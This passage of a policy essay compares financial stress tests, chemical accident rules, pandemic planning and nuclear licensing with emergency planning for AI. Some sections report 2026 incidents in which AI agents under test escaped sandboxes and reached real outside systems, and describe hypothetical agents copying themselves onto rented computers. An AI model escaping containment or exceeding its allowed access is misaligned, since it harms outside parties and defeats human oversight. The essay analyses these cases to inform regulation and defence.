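### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

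An earlier American regulator had tied capital to a stress test, with very poor results. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy and guarantee home loans, and by mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt. From 2002 the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) required the two companies to hold enough capital to survive ten years of falling house prices and extreme interest rates, plus 30% for management and operational risks. Well-known economists concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting this standard was "effectively zero".

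Both companies exceeded the requirement in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of OFHEO's model that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which caused most of the losses. OFHEO had estimated the model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. During the crisis, borrowers defaulted four to five times as often as the model predicted. The economists then asked what the regulator would have seen if it had updated the model every quarter but kept its own scenario for house prices.

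| Version of the model | When estimated losses passed the 0.45% legal minimum for capital | Estimated loss when the companies failed |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Updated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Updated, with extra data such as local unemployment | Near the end of 2007 | About 3.7% |

The original model produced a warning in the quarter the companies failed, and an updated one would have produced it three quarters earlier.

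The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO copied house prices in a group of southern states between 1984 and 1993, which fell 11% from peak to trough, while national prices fell almost 18% after 2006. Frame and colleagues do not consider this a flaw in itself, because a regulator could always choose a scenario too extreme to be worth guarding against. They object more to the timing. In OFHEO's scenario, prices rose slightly for the first ten quarters, when new borrowers are increasingly likely to default. With the real price path and the fullest model, the estimated loss would already have been 0.67% in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the collapse.

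Even then, the test would have had a third weakness, because it covered only loans already on the companies' books. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Congress's auditors had advised against including future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative. AI regulators face a similar choice when a developer is about to replace the model they have just assessed.

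OFHEO may have left the model unchanged for procedural reasons. The law required it to disclose the whole test, and it had published every scenario, equation and parameter in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so any material change would have been cumbersome. Publication let outsiders examine the model and allowed the economists to rebuild it so precisely. But outsiders who examined it in 2002 were reassured by it, and public access did not make the regulator update it.

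### Silicon Valley Bank and falling interest rates

OFHEO's test included both a large rise and a large fall in interest rates, because Congress had specified them. The Fed's main scenarios shortly before 2023 included only low or falling rates. The scenario published in February 2022 kept short-term rates near zero throughout, because the central bank cuts rates in a typical recession. Over the following year, the Fed raised its policy rate from near zero to more than 4.5% to fight inflation.

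Silicon Valley Bank had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds while interest rates were low. Such bonds lose value when rates rise, because new bonds pay more. A ten-year bond paying 1.5% a year loses about 20% of its market value if the going rate rises to 4%, and gains about 10% if the rate falls to 0.5%. A test that assumed falling rates would therefore have shown a gain on the bonds whose losses ruined the bank. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

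The scenario did not cause the failure, because the bank had grown so quickly that its first supervisory stress test was not due until 2024. The rules also let a bank of its size leave paper losses on bonds out of its capital ratio, so a scenario with rising rates would have revealed the danger only under different accounting. But the case shows that a scenario can be severe in one respect and mild in another. The Fed's scenario assumed worse unemployment and house prices than anything in 2022, but a smaller interest rate shock than the one that occurred. Like the large pipe break in a reactor, it could only represent events that were no worse in any respect.

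Barr says the Fed has since tried several scenarios, including one with high inflation and a weak economy, without tying them to capital requirements. The main scenario still follows the old pattern. According to the Federal Reserve, interest rates fell again in the 2026 test, though by less than the year before.

### Should banks see the test in advance?

The Fed traditionally published its scenario early in the year, after it had recorded each bank's loans and investments, so a bank could not rearrange them in response. It described its models but kept some details secret. In December 2024, banking trade associations sued. They complained that opaque models made capital requirements volatile and sometimes unjust (Hintze, 2026). A bank that must hold billions more in capital because of a calculation can reasonably ask to see it, and its staff may find mistakes the regulator missed.

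In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for public comment on its models, its method for designing scenarios and the scenarios for 2026. Michael Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, voted against the plan. He expected the comment process to slow changes, as it may have done at OFHEO. He also expected it to push changes toward lower requirements, because banks would object to whatever raised their requirements and keep quiet about losses that the models underestimated.

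He also expected banks to prepare for the test instead of for a recession. His example was what traders called "macro hedges", short-term contracts that some banks bought in the late 2010s and that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the banks would have had to keep renewing them at prices that soon became prohibitive. The example supports both sides to some extent, since banks did this without full disclosure and supervisors eventually stopped it.

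If every bank adopts the Fed's model as its own, they may all buy the assets it treats most favorably. Barr calls this a "model monoculture". It would turn the model's mistakes into a common-cause failure across the banking system.

The proposals also changed the models. Barr calculated that the new models of credit, trading and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, or about $115 billion of capital. The Fed expected a new model of banks' income to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model would rely partly on the banking industry's own estimates.

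The Fed kept each bank's buffer unchanged until 2027 while it considered the comments, as Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) reported. Barr dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026) and described the delay as the stagnation he had predicted.

*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. The Fed will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on any material change to its models. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* describes two further changes. Banks with large trading operations will face two different market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. From 2028 the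 buffer will also depend on the average of a bank's last two results.

The Fed expects the year-to-year volatility of requirements to fall by about half, which is roughly what averaging would achieve by itself. If *X* is the result of a single year's test, the change in the two-year average from one year to the next is

(*X*ₜ + *X*ₜ₋₁)/2 − (*X*ₜ₋₁ + *X*ₜ₋₂)/2 = (*X*ₜ − *X*ₜ₋₂)/2

If results vary independently from year to year, averaging typically halves the change. But it also slows the response, so a bank that suddenly takes on more risk will feel only half the effect in the first year.

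The Fed has not run a test under the new rules, so we don't yet know whether Barr's fears were justified. Barr proposed that the Fed stop using the test to set requirements and raise the fixed buffers to compensate. It could then run as many secret scenarios as it liked, because the legal case for publishing them rests on their consequences for each bank. However, fixed buffers would fit individual banks less well.

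A regulator of AI would face the same problem with an escape drill. If developers know that the drill always takes place at 3 a.m. on a public holiday, they can hire extra staff just for that night, the equivalent of a macro hedge. The regulator could publish the time limits and keep the date secret. But if a developer could lose its licence for failing the drill, it would have a strong claim to see and challenge the examiner's scoring.

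### What developers' assessments said about escaping agents

Like a bank that uses an internal risk model, a developer that assesses its own AI model may benefit from a low risk estimate, which could let it release the model sooner and spend less on safeguards. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached real outside systems. These incidents can be compared with what developers had published beforehand.

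Anthropic rated risk as "very low" in its July 2026 system card, the safety document published with a new model, and as "low" in its September card. The incidents would justify a higher rating, but whether they proved the July rating wrong depends on what it measured. In a 2025 trial report on sabotage, Anthropic had used "very low" for the risk that a model, acting on its own against its developer's intentions, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. A break-in at another company is serious but not a catastrophe, so it can happen even if a rating of that kind is correct.

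Frameworks that the four developers published or used in 2025 show where an escaped test agent would have fitted.

| Developer | Main dangers covered | Closest match to an escaped test agent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weapons, and AI that automates AI research | Sabotage that leads to catastrophe |
| Google | Weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation, AI research and misaligned models | A model able to undermine human control |
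| Meta | Cyber attacks, and chemical and biological weapons | Cyber attacks |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI that improves itself | Undermining safeguards, a topic for further research |

All four came close to describing this failure. They focused on how capable a model was and on the severe harm that might follow, and none set a limit on how often an agent under test could reach a real server. An agent that is told to attack practice computers and then attacks a real one also does not fit the usual categories, because no criminal is misusing it and it need not have any aim beyond a good test result.

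The developers also relied on the sandbox to measure danger, which may have made it harder to see that the test itself could be dangerous. A check also started the fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, when a worker looking for air leaks held a candle too close to the insulation. The Reactor Safety Study gave fires almost no weight, which its engineers could have done without trying to hide anything.

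The evidence against the banks was much stronger than anything the 2026 incidents provide. Behn and colleagues had data on many loans, a comparison group, and interest rates that gave some indication of what the lenders really believed. An outsider who suspected an AI developer of understating risk would need similar evidence, such as internal estimates higher than the published ones or a series of errors that always favoured the company.

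An honest estimate can also need a large correction after one event. Suppose a developer thought it 90% likely that its agents would escape about once in 20 years of testing, and 10% likely that they would escape about twice a year. If exactly one escape happens in the first year, the probability of the higher rate rises from 10% to about 39%. The expected rate more than triples, from about one escape in four years to about four in five years, although the first estimate may have been reasonable at the time. A change from "very low" to "low" could mean a correction of this size, or a much larger or smaller one, because neither phrase has a number attached.

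### What an independent auditor can check

Anthropic gave METR a fuller version of its 2025 sabotage report than it gave the public. METR agreed with the overall rating but disputed parts of the argument. A reviewer with this access can find a weak step in the argument or a missing path to harm, but still depends on the company for many of the facts. The reviewer also cannot compare the rating with a record of catastrophes, because no such record exists.

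The number of past events largely determines what an auditor can verify. If a bank has 10,000 loans and predicts that 1% will default in a year, the auditor expects 100 defaults. If defaults are independent, 150 would exceed that by about five times the usual random variation, and the auditor could be confident that the estimate was too low. With 100 loans, the auditor would expect one default, and seeing two would be very weak evidence that the estimate was too low. Real defaults cluster in recessions, so even bank auditors need several years of data. Escapes that reach a real company are closer to the 100-loan case.

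Developers could also predict frequent events, which would give auditors more predictions to check. A developer might forecast how many times in 10,000 test runs an agent will try and fail to reach a forbidden address, or what share of planted alarms its monitors will miss. An auditor could compare these forecasts with the logs every three months, much as bank supervisors compare trading losses with value-at-risk. The developer would have a reason to leave attempts out of the logs, so the auditor would need direct access to the network records.

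Forecasts of blocked attempts would show whether the developer understood its own sandbox, which the 2026 incidents put in doubt. Even good forecasts would not show that its estimate of a catastrophe was accurate. Illinois will require a yearly compliance audit, but an auditor could complete it without testing any of the forecasts.

Illinois developers will also choose and pay their auditors, as companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them. Frame and colleagues note that the rating agencies failed to foresee the fall in American house prices. Most others in the market missed it too, including many who were not paid by issuers, so an auditor with no conflict of interest could still miss the same risks as the developer.

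## Planning for emergencies with fixed scenarios

To prepare for an AI agent's escape, a developer has to arrange specific amounts of staff, hours, equipment and contacts. Planners can only work out those amounts from a description of the failure that includes its size and how fast it spreads. They could not work out how many people to keep on call, for example, from even an accurate estimate of how often agents escape.

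The *Module 1 report* of Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19 (Hallett, 2024) quotes a briefing that Matt Hancock received on his first day as health secretary in 2018. It put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year and the deaths in a "reasonable worst case" at 750,000. Multiplying the two gives an average of 22,500 deaths a year. No mortuary manager could use that average, because most years would bring no pandemic and the worst case would bring 33 times as many deaths. A minister can use the 3% to decide how much to spend on preparing, while a mortuary manager can use the 750,000, together with the number of weeks over which people die, to work out how much space to find.

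### The American chemical accident rule

American sites that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals must calculate how far a worst-case release would spread. The rule is in eCFR's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994), part of the online edition of the federal regulations, and it fixes most of the scenario in advance. For a toxic gas stored under pressure, the calculation works like this:

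1. The owner finds the largest amount that any single tank or pipe holds.
2. All of it escapes at ground level over ten minutes.
3. The wind blows at only 1.5 metres per second and the air is very stable, so the gas disperses slowly. The day is as hot as the hottest of the past three years.
4. Alarms, sprays and automatic valves do not help. The owner may count only passive barriers, such as walls, and only if they would survive the accident.
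5. The owner calculates how far the gas travels before it thins to a concentration listed in the rule.
6. The owner estimates how many people live within a circle of that radius, and notes any schools, hospitals and prisons.

If a tank holds 18 tonnes of gas, 1.8 tonnes escape each minute, and the calculated distance is 3 kilometres, the circle covers about 28 square kilometres. At 1,000 people per square kilometre, about 28,000 people live inside it. The gas would reach only those downwind, but planners have to consider everyone in the circle because nobody knows the wind direction in advance. At 1.5 metres per second, the gas would take about 33 minutes to reach the edge, so a warning system that needs an hour would be too slow. The local fire service can plan around this area, population and time limit without anyone estimating how often such tanks break.

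The distance also helps decide the site's legal duties. According to EPA's *How many worst-case release scenarios must be analyzed*, an owner may have to analyse every process on a site to find the release that reaches furthest. The lightest set of duties, Program 1, applies if the gas would not reach any home, school or other public place. The site must also have had no accident in the past five years that killed or injured anyone outside it or required an environmental clean-up, and it must have coordinated its plans with local emergency services. Owners who don't qualify for Program 1 need a management system and a more extensive prevention programme. They also need their own emergency plan, equipment and training, unless they leave the response to local services.

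Because the rule counts only the release from a single vessel, it gives owners a good reason to store less in each one. Replacing a 90-tonne tank with three 30-tonne tanks would cut the assumed release by two-thirds, and would make the site safer if only one tank broke. But the rule leaves out common-cause failures, such as a fire that bursts all three tanks and releases 90 tonnes, three times the official "worst case".

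A plan for the largest release may be a poor guide to ordinary leaks. Before Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry neglected small leaks because it focused on large ones. The chemical rule therefore requires at least one "alternative" scenario for each toxic substance, which must be more likely than the worst case and, if possible, reach people outside the site. The owner might choose a split hose or an overfilled tank, and may assume typical weather and allow for any alarms or sprays that would still work. The owner only has to judge that the scenario is more likely, without estimating its probability, and an engineer can usually make that comparison with confidence.

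Under the eCFR, sites with their own response teams must also test their emergency notifications every year, talk through an accident in a "tabletop" exercise at least every three years, and normally hold a field exercise, which sends out people and equipment, at least every ten. The first tabletop exercise is due by 21 December 2026. Within 90 days of each tabletop or field exercise, the owner must write up the lessons and a schedule for acting on them.

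Owners review the calculations every five years, or within six months of a change that could double or halve the distance. An AI regulator could copy the second trigger, for example by requiring a developer to redo its emergency plan whenever a new model could reach twice as many outside computers in the same time.

### How one influenza scenario misled British planners

Before Covid-19, British officials grouped similar risks together and planned for one "reasonable worst case scenario" in each group. They had two for infectious disease. One was pandemic influenza and the other was a new disease, which they assumed would stay small. Hallett sets out the figures:

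| Risk assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from another new disease | Other casualties from that disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

More than 200,000 British death certificates mention Covid-19, about 1,000 times the deaths in the smaller 2019 scenario and a quarter of those in the larger one. The influenza scenario was therefore severe enough, at least in deaths, but its assumptions about the response misled planners.

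The influenza scenario left out countermeasures because officials thought their effect was too hard to predict. Plans focused on coping with mass illness, as if nobody could prevent it. The scenario for other diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would contain the outbreak while it was still small. Neither scenario gave officials a reason to build a system that could test, trace and isolate millions of people. Hallett found that officials had not properly considered the skills, technology and infrastructure such a system would need.

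The smaller scenario came from the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. Expert advisers had called a new disease of this kind "likely", but added that "no estimate of likelihood or impact could at this stage be suggested". The health department still used the SARS figures. Hallett calls this a significant error, because it led planners to expect that a new disease other than influenza would not spread easily enough to cause a pandemic. According to successive risk assessments, the department also had a national plan for SARS, but the government could not produce one when the inquiry asked for it, and Hallett is not satisfied that it ever existed.

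Katharine Hammond, who ran the office that produced the risk assessments, told the inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. She said her office lacked the staff for many pandemic scenarios, and that the system relied on adapting general capabilities quickly. This is a serious objection to long lists of scenarios, but adding one more, a disease as widespread as influenza that isolation could slow, would have been enough to expose the missing test-and-trace system.

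Hallett also wants officials to give less weight to likelihood, because a scenario had to pass a likelihood threshold to be included in the assessment. Mark Sedwill, the head of the civil service when the pandemic began, described nearly the opposite problem. He said the government acted slowly in early 2020 because it focused too much on whether the worst case would happen and not enough on what was likely to happen (Civil Service World, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). Both can be right, because a low probability is a weak reason to leave a disaster out of a plan, but once an emergency has started, officials need a forecast of that particular emergency. A review of the 2009 swine flu response had already noted concern that people might mistake the worst case for a prediction.

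In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), Hallett recommended that the UK's governments stop relying on single worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk. She asked them to consider how to prevent an emergency, how several emergencies might combine, who would be most vulnerable and what the country could realistically do in response. She also called for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years.

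The UK Government (2025) agreed that it should keep improving its risk assessments and should not plan around a single scenario. It now updates the national risk assessment several times a year. It has also worked on plans for each catastrophic risk, with trigger points and named decision-makers, and promised a large national exercise every year. Hallett wanted to stop having one department lead on each emergency, at least for emergencies that affect the whole country, but ministers kept this system and gave the Cabinet Office a larger role. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) marked the recommendation for simpler committees as closed that July, but not the one on risk assessment.

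### Fifteen national scenarios in the United States

In the mid-2000s, the US Department of Homeland Security asked federal, state and local agencies to prepare for the same 15 disasters, called the National Planning Scenarios. Twelve were deliberate attacks, and the others were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. Each scenario included specific numbers, such as 17,500 people killed and 100,000 sent to hospital by the gas released when attackers blow up a chlorine tank. Officials used the scenarios to work out which capabilities the country needed, such as evacuation and extra hospital capacity.

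The list reflected the years after the attacks of September 2001. It had no flood, tornado or wildfire, although many towns were far more likely to face one of those than a nerve gas attack. In March 2011 President Obama ordered a new approach based on capabilities useful in any kind of disaster. From 2012 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had states and large cities write their own threat assessments. A community picks the threats that worry it most and describes an example of each, including its time, place and size. It then sets targets, such as evacuating a certain number of people within a certain number of hours.

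The United States therefore still plans with scenarios, but local officials now write them. They know which bridge floods first and which hospital has no generator, so their plans should suit the place better. But the country lost a common standard for measuring preparedness. If one state plans for a flood that displaces 5,000 people and its neighbour plans for an earthquake that displaces 50,000, meeting their targets doesn't show that they are equally well prepared. Congress's auditors complained for years that FEMA had no clear, measurable national requirements. In 2018 FEMA standardised the wording of the targets, which made them easier to compare, but communities still chose how severe their disasters would be. The European Code likewise lets AI developers choose the severity of the scenarios they plan for.

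Local plans can also depend on the same outside help. If ten states each expect to borrow 500 ventilators from their neighbours, their plans work in a local disaster but all fail in a national one. Reviewers can notice this only by comparing the plans.

### Response plans for AI emergencies

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public body that would organise emergency planning for AI around a set of scenarios. Developers' safety policies say when a company will stop or restrict a model, but they tell others little about what it would do if those precautions failed. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios for a Scenario Response Registry. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file "if-then" plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources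 they had set aside. The registry would check the plans for gaps and overlaps. The scenarios could be widely available, while the plans stayed confidential.

Suppose an agent escapes and starts copies of itself on rented computers. The developer plans for the cloud provider to shut those computers down within 15 minutes, but the provider plans to close an account only after its lawyers have reviewed a written request, which takes a day. Each plan looks sensible on its own, so someone has to compare them to find the conflict.

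The registry does not need an agreed probability, because companies that disagree about how likely a disaster is can still tell each other what they would do if it happened. Mengesha also cites experiments with climate change games, in which players who didn't know exactly where the catastrophic threshold lay stopped contributing enough to avoid it, although they all wanted to. This supports the registry only in part, because filing plans would reduce uncertainty about what other companies will do, but not about where the threshold is.

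Developers would need an incentive to take part, because each would pay for its own preparations while everyone shared the benefit. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. But it could easily protect the bond by setting the trigger so high that it is almost never met.

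The scenarios in such a registry would have no acceptance criterion, so they would not be full reference failure scenarios. A developer would have to file a plan for stopping an escaped agent, but would not have to show that it could do so within 15 minutes. Mengesha accepts that some organisations might file plans they could not or would not carry out. Reading the filings would not be enough to catch such plans, since Britain's risk assessments cited a SARS plan for 11 years without anyone exposing the problem. Even the smallest version of the registry that Mengesha describes includes regular tabletop exercises, which seem most likely to expose an empty plan.

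The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two such exercises with AI companies in 2024. It used the lessons to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and the government should share information about attacks on AI systems. Developers and governments have published much less about exercises in which the AI agent itself is out of control.

#### When a response should start

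A registry can prepare people only for the scenarios it contains. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a trigger for emergency response that needs no list of scenarios. Before releasing a powerful model, a developer would write a safety case arguing that the model does not threaten national security. The developer might claim, for example, that the model cannot help a non-specialist find and exploit security holes. Any event that weakened a claim in the safety case would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then coordinate containment, investigate the cause and order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

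This proposal could catch a failure that nobody had imagined, but a developer that made few or vague claims would have few incidents to report. It also covers only publicly released models, so it would not apply to agents that escape during tests before release. An agency that learns of an unfamiliar failure still needs people and equipment to respond, which it will not have unless it planned for something similar.

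In China, the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes official guidelines, issued that September, that sort incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines divide emergency work into four phases: preparing, watching for early signs, responding and recovering. Zhang and colleagues want developers to commit to testing for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. They say this would help mainly with the first two phases, and compare it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. A government that adopted their proposal would still have to plan its response.

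Officials also need rules for when to involve other countries. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for this and applies them to ten real and constructed incidents. Under these criteria, five incidents needed international coordination, two needed an alert, and three were discarded. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as a state-sponsored cyber attack.

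Existing laws often apply only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues read California's law as treating the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The developer could detect the theft at once but might never learn of the harm, because the thief would use the model elsewhere. They propose escalating such a theft immediately, just as countries must report a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization.

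Some harms have no obvious starting point. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If officials treat that number as an emergency, the emergency never ends, but if they don't, they may never respond. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a tolerable rate and acting when the rate changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. A drill with a set start time would be little use for this kind of problem, so fixed scenarios suit sudden failures much better than gradual ones.

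### How many scenarios are enough?

Each scenario in a plan makes demands on the same staff and equipment. If the emergencies happen one at a time, a developer needs enough of each resource for the scenario that demands the most of it:

*Q*ᵢ = max(*q*ᵢ(1), *q*ᵢ(2), …, *q*ᵢ(*n*))

Here *q*ᵢ(*s*) is the amount of resource *i* that scenario *s* requires, and *Q*ᵢ is the amount the developer must have. The numbers in this example are invented.

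| Scenario | Staff needed in the first hour | Outside organisations to contact | Days of round-the-clock work |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes during a test | 6 | 50 | 2 |
| A thief copies the model's weights | 4 | 10 | 30 |
| A faulty update reaches hospitals | 10 | 2,000 | 3 |
| Criminals use the model against a power company | 5 | 40 | 2 |
| **What the developer needs** | **10** | **2,000** | **30** |

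Removing the power company scenario from this list would not change the bottom row, but removing the faulty update would cut the contact list from 2,000 organisations to 50. A new scenario is therefore worth adding if it requires more of something than the existing ones do, or requires something they don't. This partly answers Hammond's worry about cost, because a planner can discard many scenarios after a quick comparison and prepare in detail for only a few.

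In all four cases, the developer needs someone awake with the authority to act, logs that an intruder cannot alter and an up-to-date list of contacts. Other capacities help only in some cases. A switch that stops an escaped agent does nothing about stolen weights, because the thief can run the model on other computers. If someone used AI to make a biological weapon, most of the response would fall to hospitals and public health agencies, and the developer's preparations could not replace them.

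The formula can fail when emergencies overlap. Hallett found that British planners had not adequately considered such overlaps. Ten staff could deal with an escaped agent and a theft in the same hour (6 + 4), but an escape and a faulty update would need 16 (6 + 10). Such combinations are plausible, since an escaped agent might itself steal the weights. A developer should at least check the pairs in which one failure could cause the other.

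Scenarios should also differ in the kind of response they call for. British planners planned for a small outbreak that they could contain and a huge one that they assumed they could not, but for nothing in between. A developer that planned only for one escaped agent and for a worldwide catastrophe would be similarly unprepared for events in between, such as the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents.

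## Rules that combine fixed scenarios and risk estimates

A fixed list of scenarios may not include the emergency that happens, and a risk estimate can be wrong by a factor of a thousand without anyone noticing. Nuclear regulators have combined the two in three ways. They use estimates to choose which accidents a plant must survive, keep some requirements in force however low the estimated risk is, and use estimates to look for accidents missing from the list.

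### Using estimates to choose the accidents

The standard American list of design-basis accidents fits poorly if a reactor's coolant is gas, molten salt or liquid metal, because there may be no high-pressure water pipe to break. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, has set out a method for deriving a separate list for each design, known as NEI 18-04. As NEI (2019) describes it, the designer:

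1. draws event trees and estimates how often each accident sequence would happen at the whole plant, which may contain several reactors;
2. estimates the radiation dose that a person at the plant's boundary would receive in the 30 days after a release;
3. places each sequence on a chart of frequency against dose, and compares it with a target line;
4. chooses the equipment that will count as safety-related;
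5. takes the sequences in the middle frequency band and analyses them again, assuming that only the safety-related equipment is available. These are the design-basis accidents.

| Category | Expected frequency at one plant | Target dose at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated events | Once in 100 years or more often | Up to 1 rem |
| Design-basis events | Once in 100 to once in 10,000 years | 1 rem, rising to 25 rem for the rarest |
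| Beyond-design-basis events | Once in 10,000 to once in 2 million years | 25 rem, rising to 750 rem for the rarest |

In the middle band, the target dose *D* in rem for a sequence that happens *f* times a year is roughly

*D* = (0.01 / *f*)^0.7

An accident expected once in 1,000 years has a target of 5 rem. The targets become stricter as accidents get worse. Frequency multiplied by dose is 0.01 rem a year for an accident expected once in 100 years, but about 0.0004 rem a year for the rarest accidents on the chart. The method therefore treats a rare disaster as worse than a frequent minor accident with the same average harm.

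Suppose a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor loses its main cooling once in 10 years. An electric fan takes over, but fails once in 50 attempts. If it fails, a set of panels removes the heat without power. The reactor therefore loses both the main cooling and the fan about once in 500 years, which is in the middle band. The designer classes the panels as safety-related and must show that, with only the panels working, the dose at the boundary stays within 25 rem. An air filter might catch some radioactive material in a real accident, but the designer can't count on it in this analysis unless it is also classed as safety-related.

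NEI warns designers not to treat the target line as the border between acceptable and unacceptable results. The estimates help designers choose which accidents to study, and the 25 rem limit then determines pass or fail.

An error in the estimate can wrongly remove an accident from the list. If the designer believed the fan failed only once in 2,000 attempts, the same loss of cooling would appear to happen once in 20,000 years. It would then fall into the rarest band and no longer produce a design-basis accident. Designers can reduce this problem by placing a sequence in both bands when its range of uncertainty crosses the boundary between them.

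That remedy needs a believable range. The teams that analysed the European ammonia store produced estimates for the failure of a truck's unloading arm that ranged from once in 480 years to once in 6.7 million years. Under the nuclear bands, one team would have classed this failure as a design-basis event, while another would have placed it below the lowest band. AI developers have even less data on their agents, so they could not yet rely on this method to decide which failures to prepare for.

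NRC staff accepted a revised version of NEI 18-04 as one way to prepare an application in *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive, Risk-Informed, and Performance-Based Methodology* (2020). In March 2026, the NRC announced Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for all types of reactor. Part 53 is optional and took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The NRC has since issued an amendment to let applicants use approvals that the Energy or War departments have already given to demonstration reactors.

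Part 53 has a similar structure to NEI's chart, but does not require anyone to use the chart. Under eCFR's *Analysis requirements*, a company must use a PRA or another systematic evaluation of risk to help choose the accidents, and must update that evaluation at least every five years. The company must then analyse the design-basis accidents deterministically.

### A minimum that a low estimate cannot remove

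A regulator can also set a fixed requirement and a risk threshold and insist on both. If *t* is the time a developer takes to stop an escaped agent in a drill, and *r* is its estimated risk, it may proceed only if

*t* ≤ *t*(limit) and *r* ≤ *r*(threshold)

A very low *r* does not allow a longer *t*. The output floor for banks similarly limits how far a bank's own model can reduce the capital the bank must hold.

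Part 53 contains two such minimums, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile. Every plant must analyse at least one design-basis accident, so a favourable estimate can change which accidents a company studies but can't reduce the number to zero. For other accidents, the company may not rely exclusively on a single piece of equipment, human action or procedure, "no matter how robust".

The NRC has proposed another such rule for microreactors, which are small enough to build in a factory. An applicant would have to show that an accident would give a person at the site boundary no more than 1 rem. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* describes two ways to do so. The applicant could analyze a deliberately extreme "maximum hypothetical accident" or a "maximum credible accident", which leaves out physically unrealistic assumptions. American regulators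 began with the second idea in the 1950s. The reactor could also contain no more than 10 tonnes of nuclear fuel material, a limit that protects the public if the dose calculation is wrong. An 11-tonne reactor would not qualify even if its calculated dose were 0.1 rem.

But a minimum may require protection that a particular company doesn't need, and companies will ask for exceptions. Power Magazine reports that the NRC's July 2026 proposal would let reactor owners propose alternatives to fixed limits on temperature, pressure or dose without applying for an exemption. Owners could also use their PRA to help show that a change to the plant was too minor to need approval in advance.

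The NRC has good reasons for this. Many of the limits reflect what engineers knew decades ago, and the agency says the new uses of PRA would supplement the deterministic rules, not replace them. But if an owner can replace a limit by presenting a better analysis, the limit no longer protects the public from a mistake in that analysis. A regulator that wants both flexibility and a firm minimum standard must specify a few non-negotiable limits.

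### Looking for accidents that the list missed

Risk estimates can also add to a fixed list. In 2012, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes safety standards that many countries follow, introduced "design extension conditions" into its standard for reactor design. These are accidents that designers must consider even though they are more severe than the design-basis accidents or involve more failures. The two groups are combinations of failures that stop short of badly damaging the fuel, such as losing both the grid and the diesel generators, and accidents in which the core melts.

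Designers find these conditions by combining engineering judgement, deterministic analysis and PRA. They look for combinations of failures that the standard list leaves out, then add equipment or procedures to prevent them or limit the harm. They may use realistic assumptions instead of the pessimistic ones that apply to design-basis accidents, which makes it affordable to prepare for more accidents.

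A duty to act on what risk studies find would have been useful before Three Mile Island, when the NRC had no procedure that obliged it to turn the Reactor Safety Study's findings into requirements. A regulator that copies the IAEA's approach therefore needs a deadline for acting on the failures its search finds, such as six months to add a new failure to the list or publish its reasons for not doing so.

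The search can only find failures that somebody has put into the model, so it would have missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse. The more lenient treatment is also a weakness because protection against a dangerous accident may be cheaper and less reliable just because regulators discovered the accident late.

### Structuralists and rationalists

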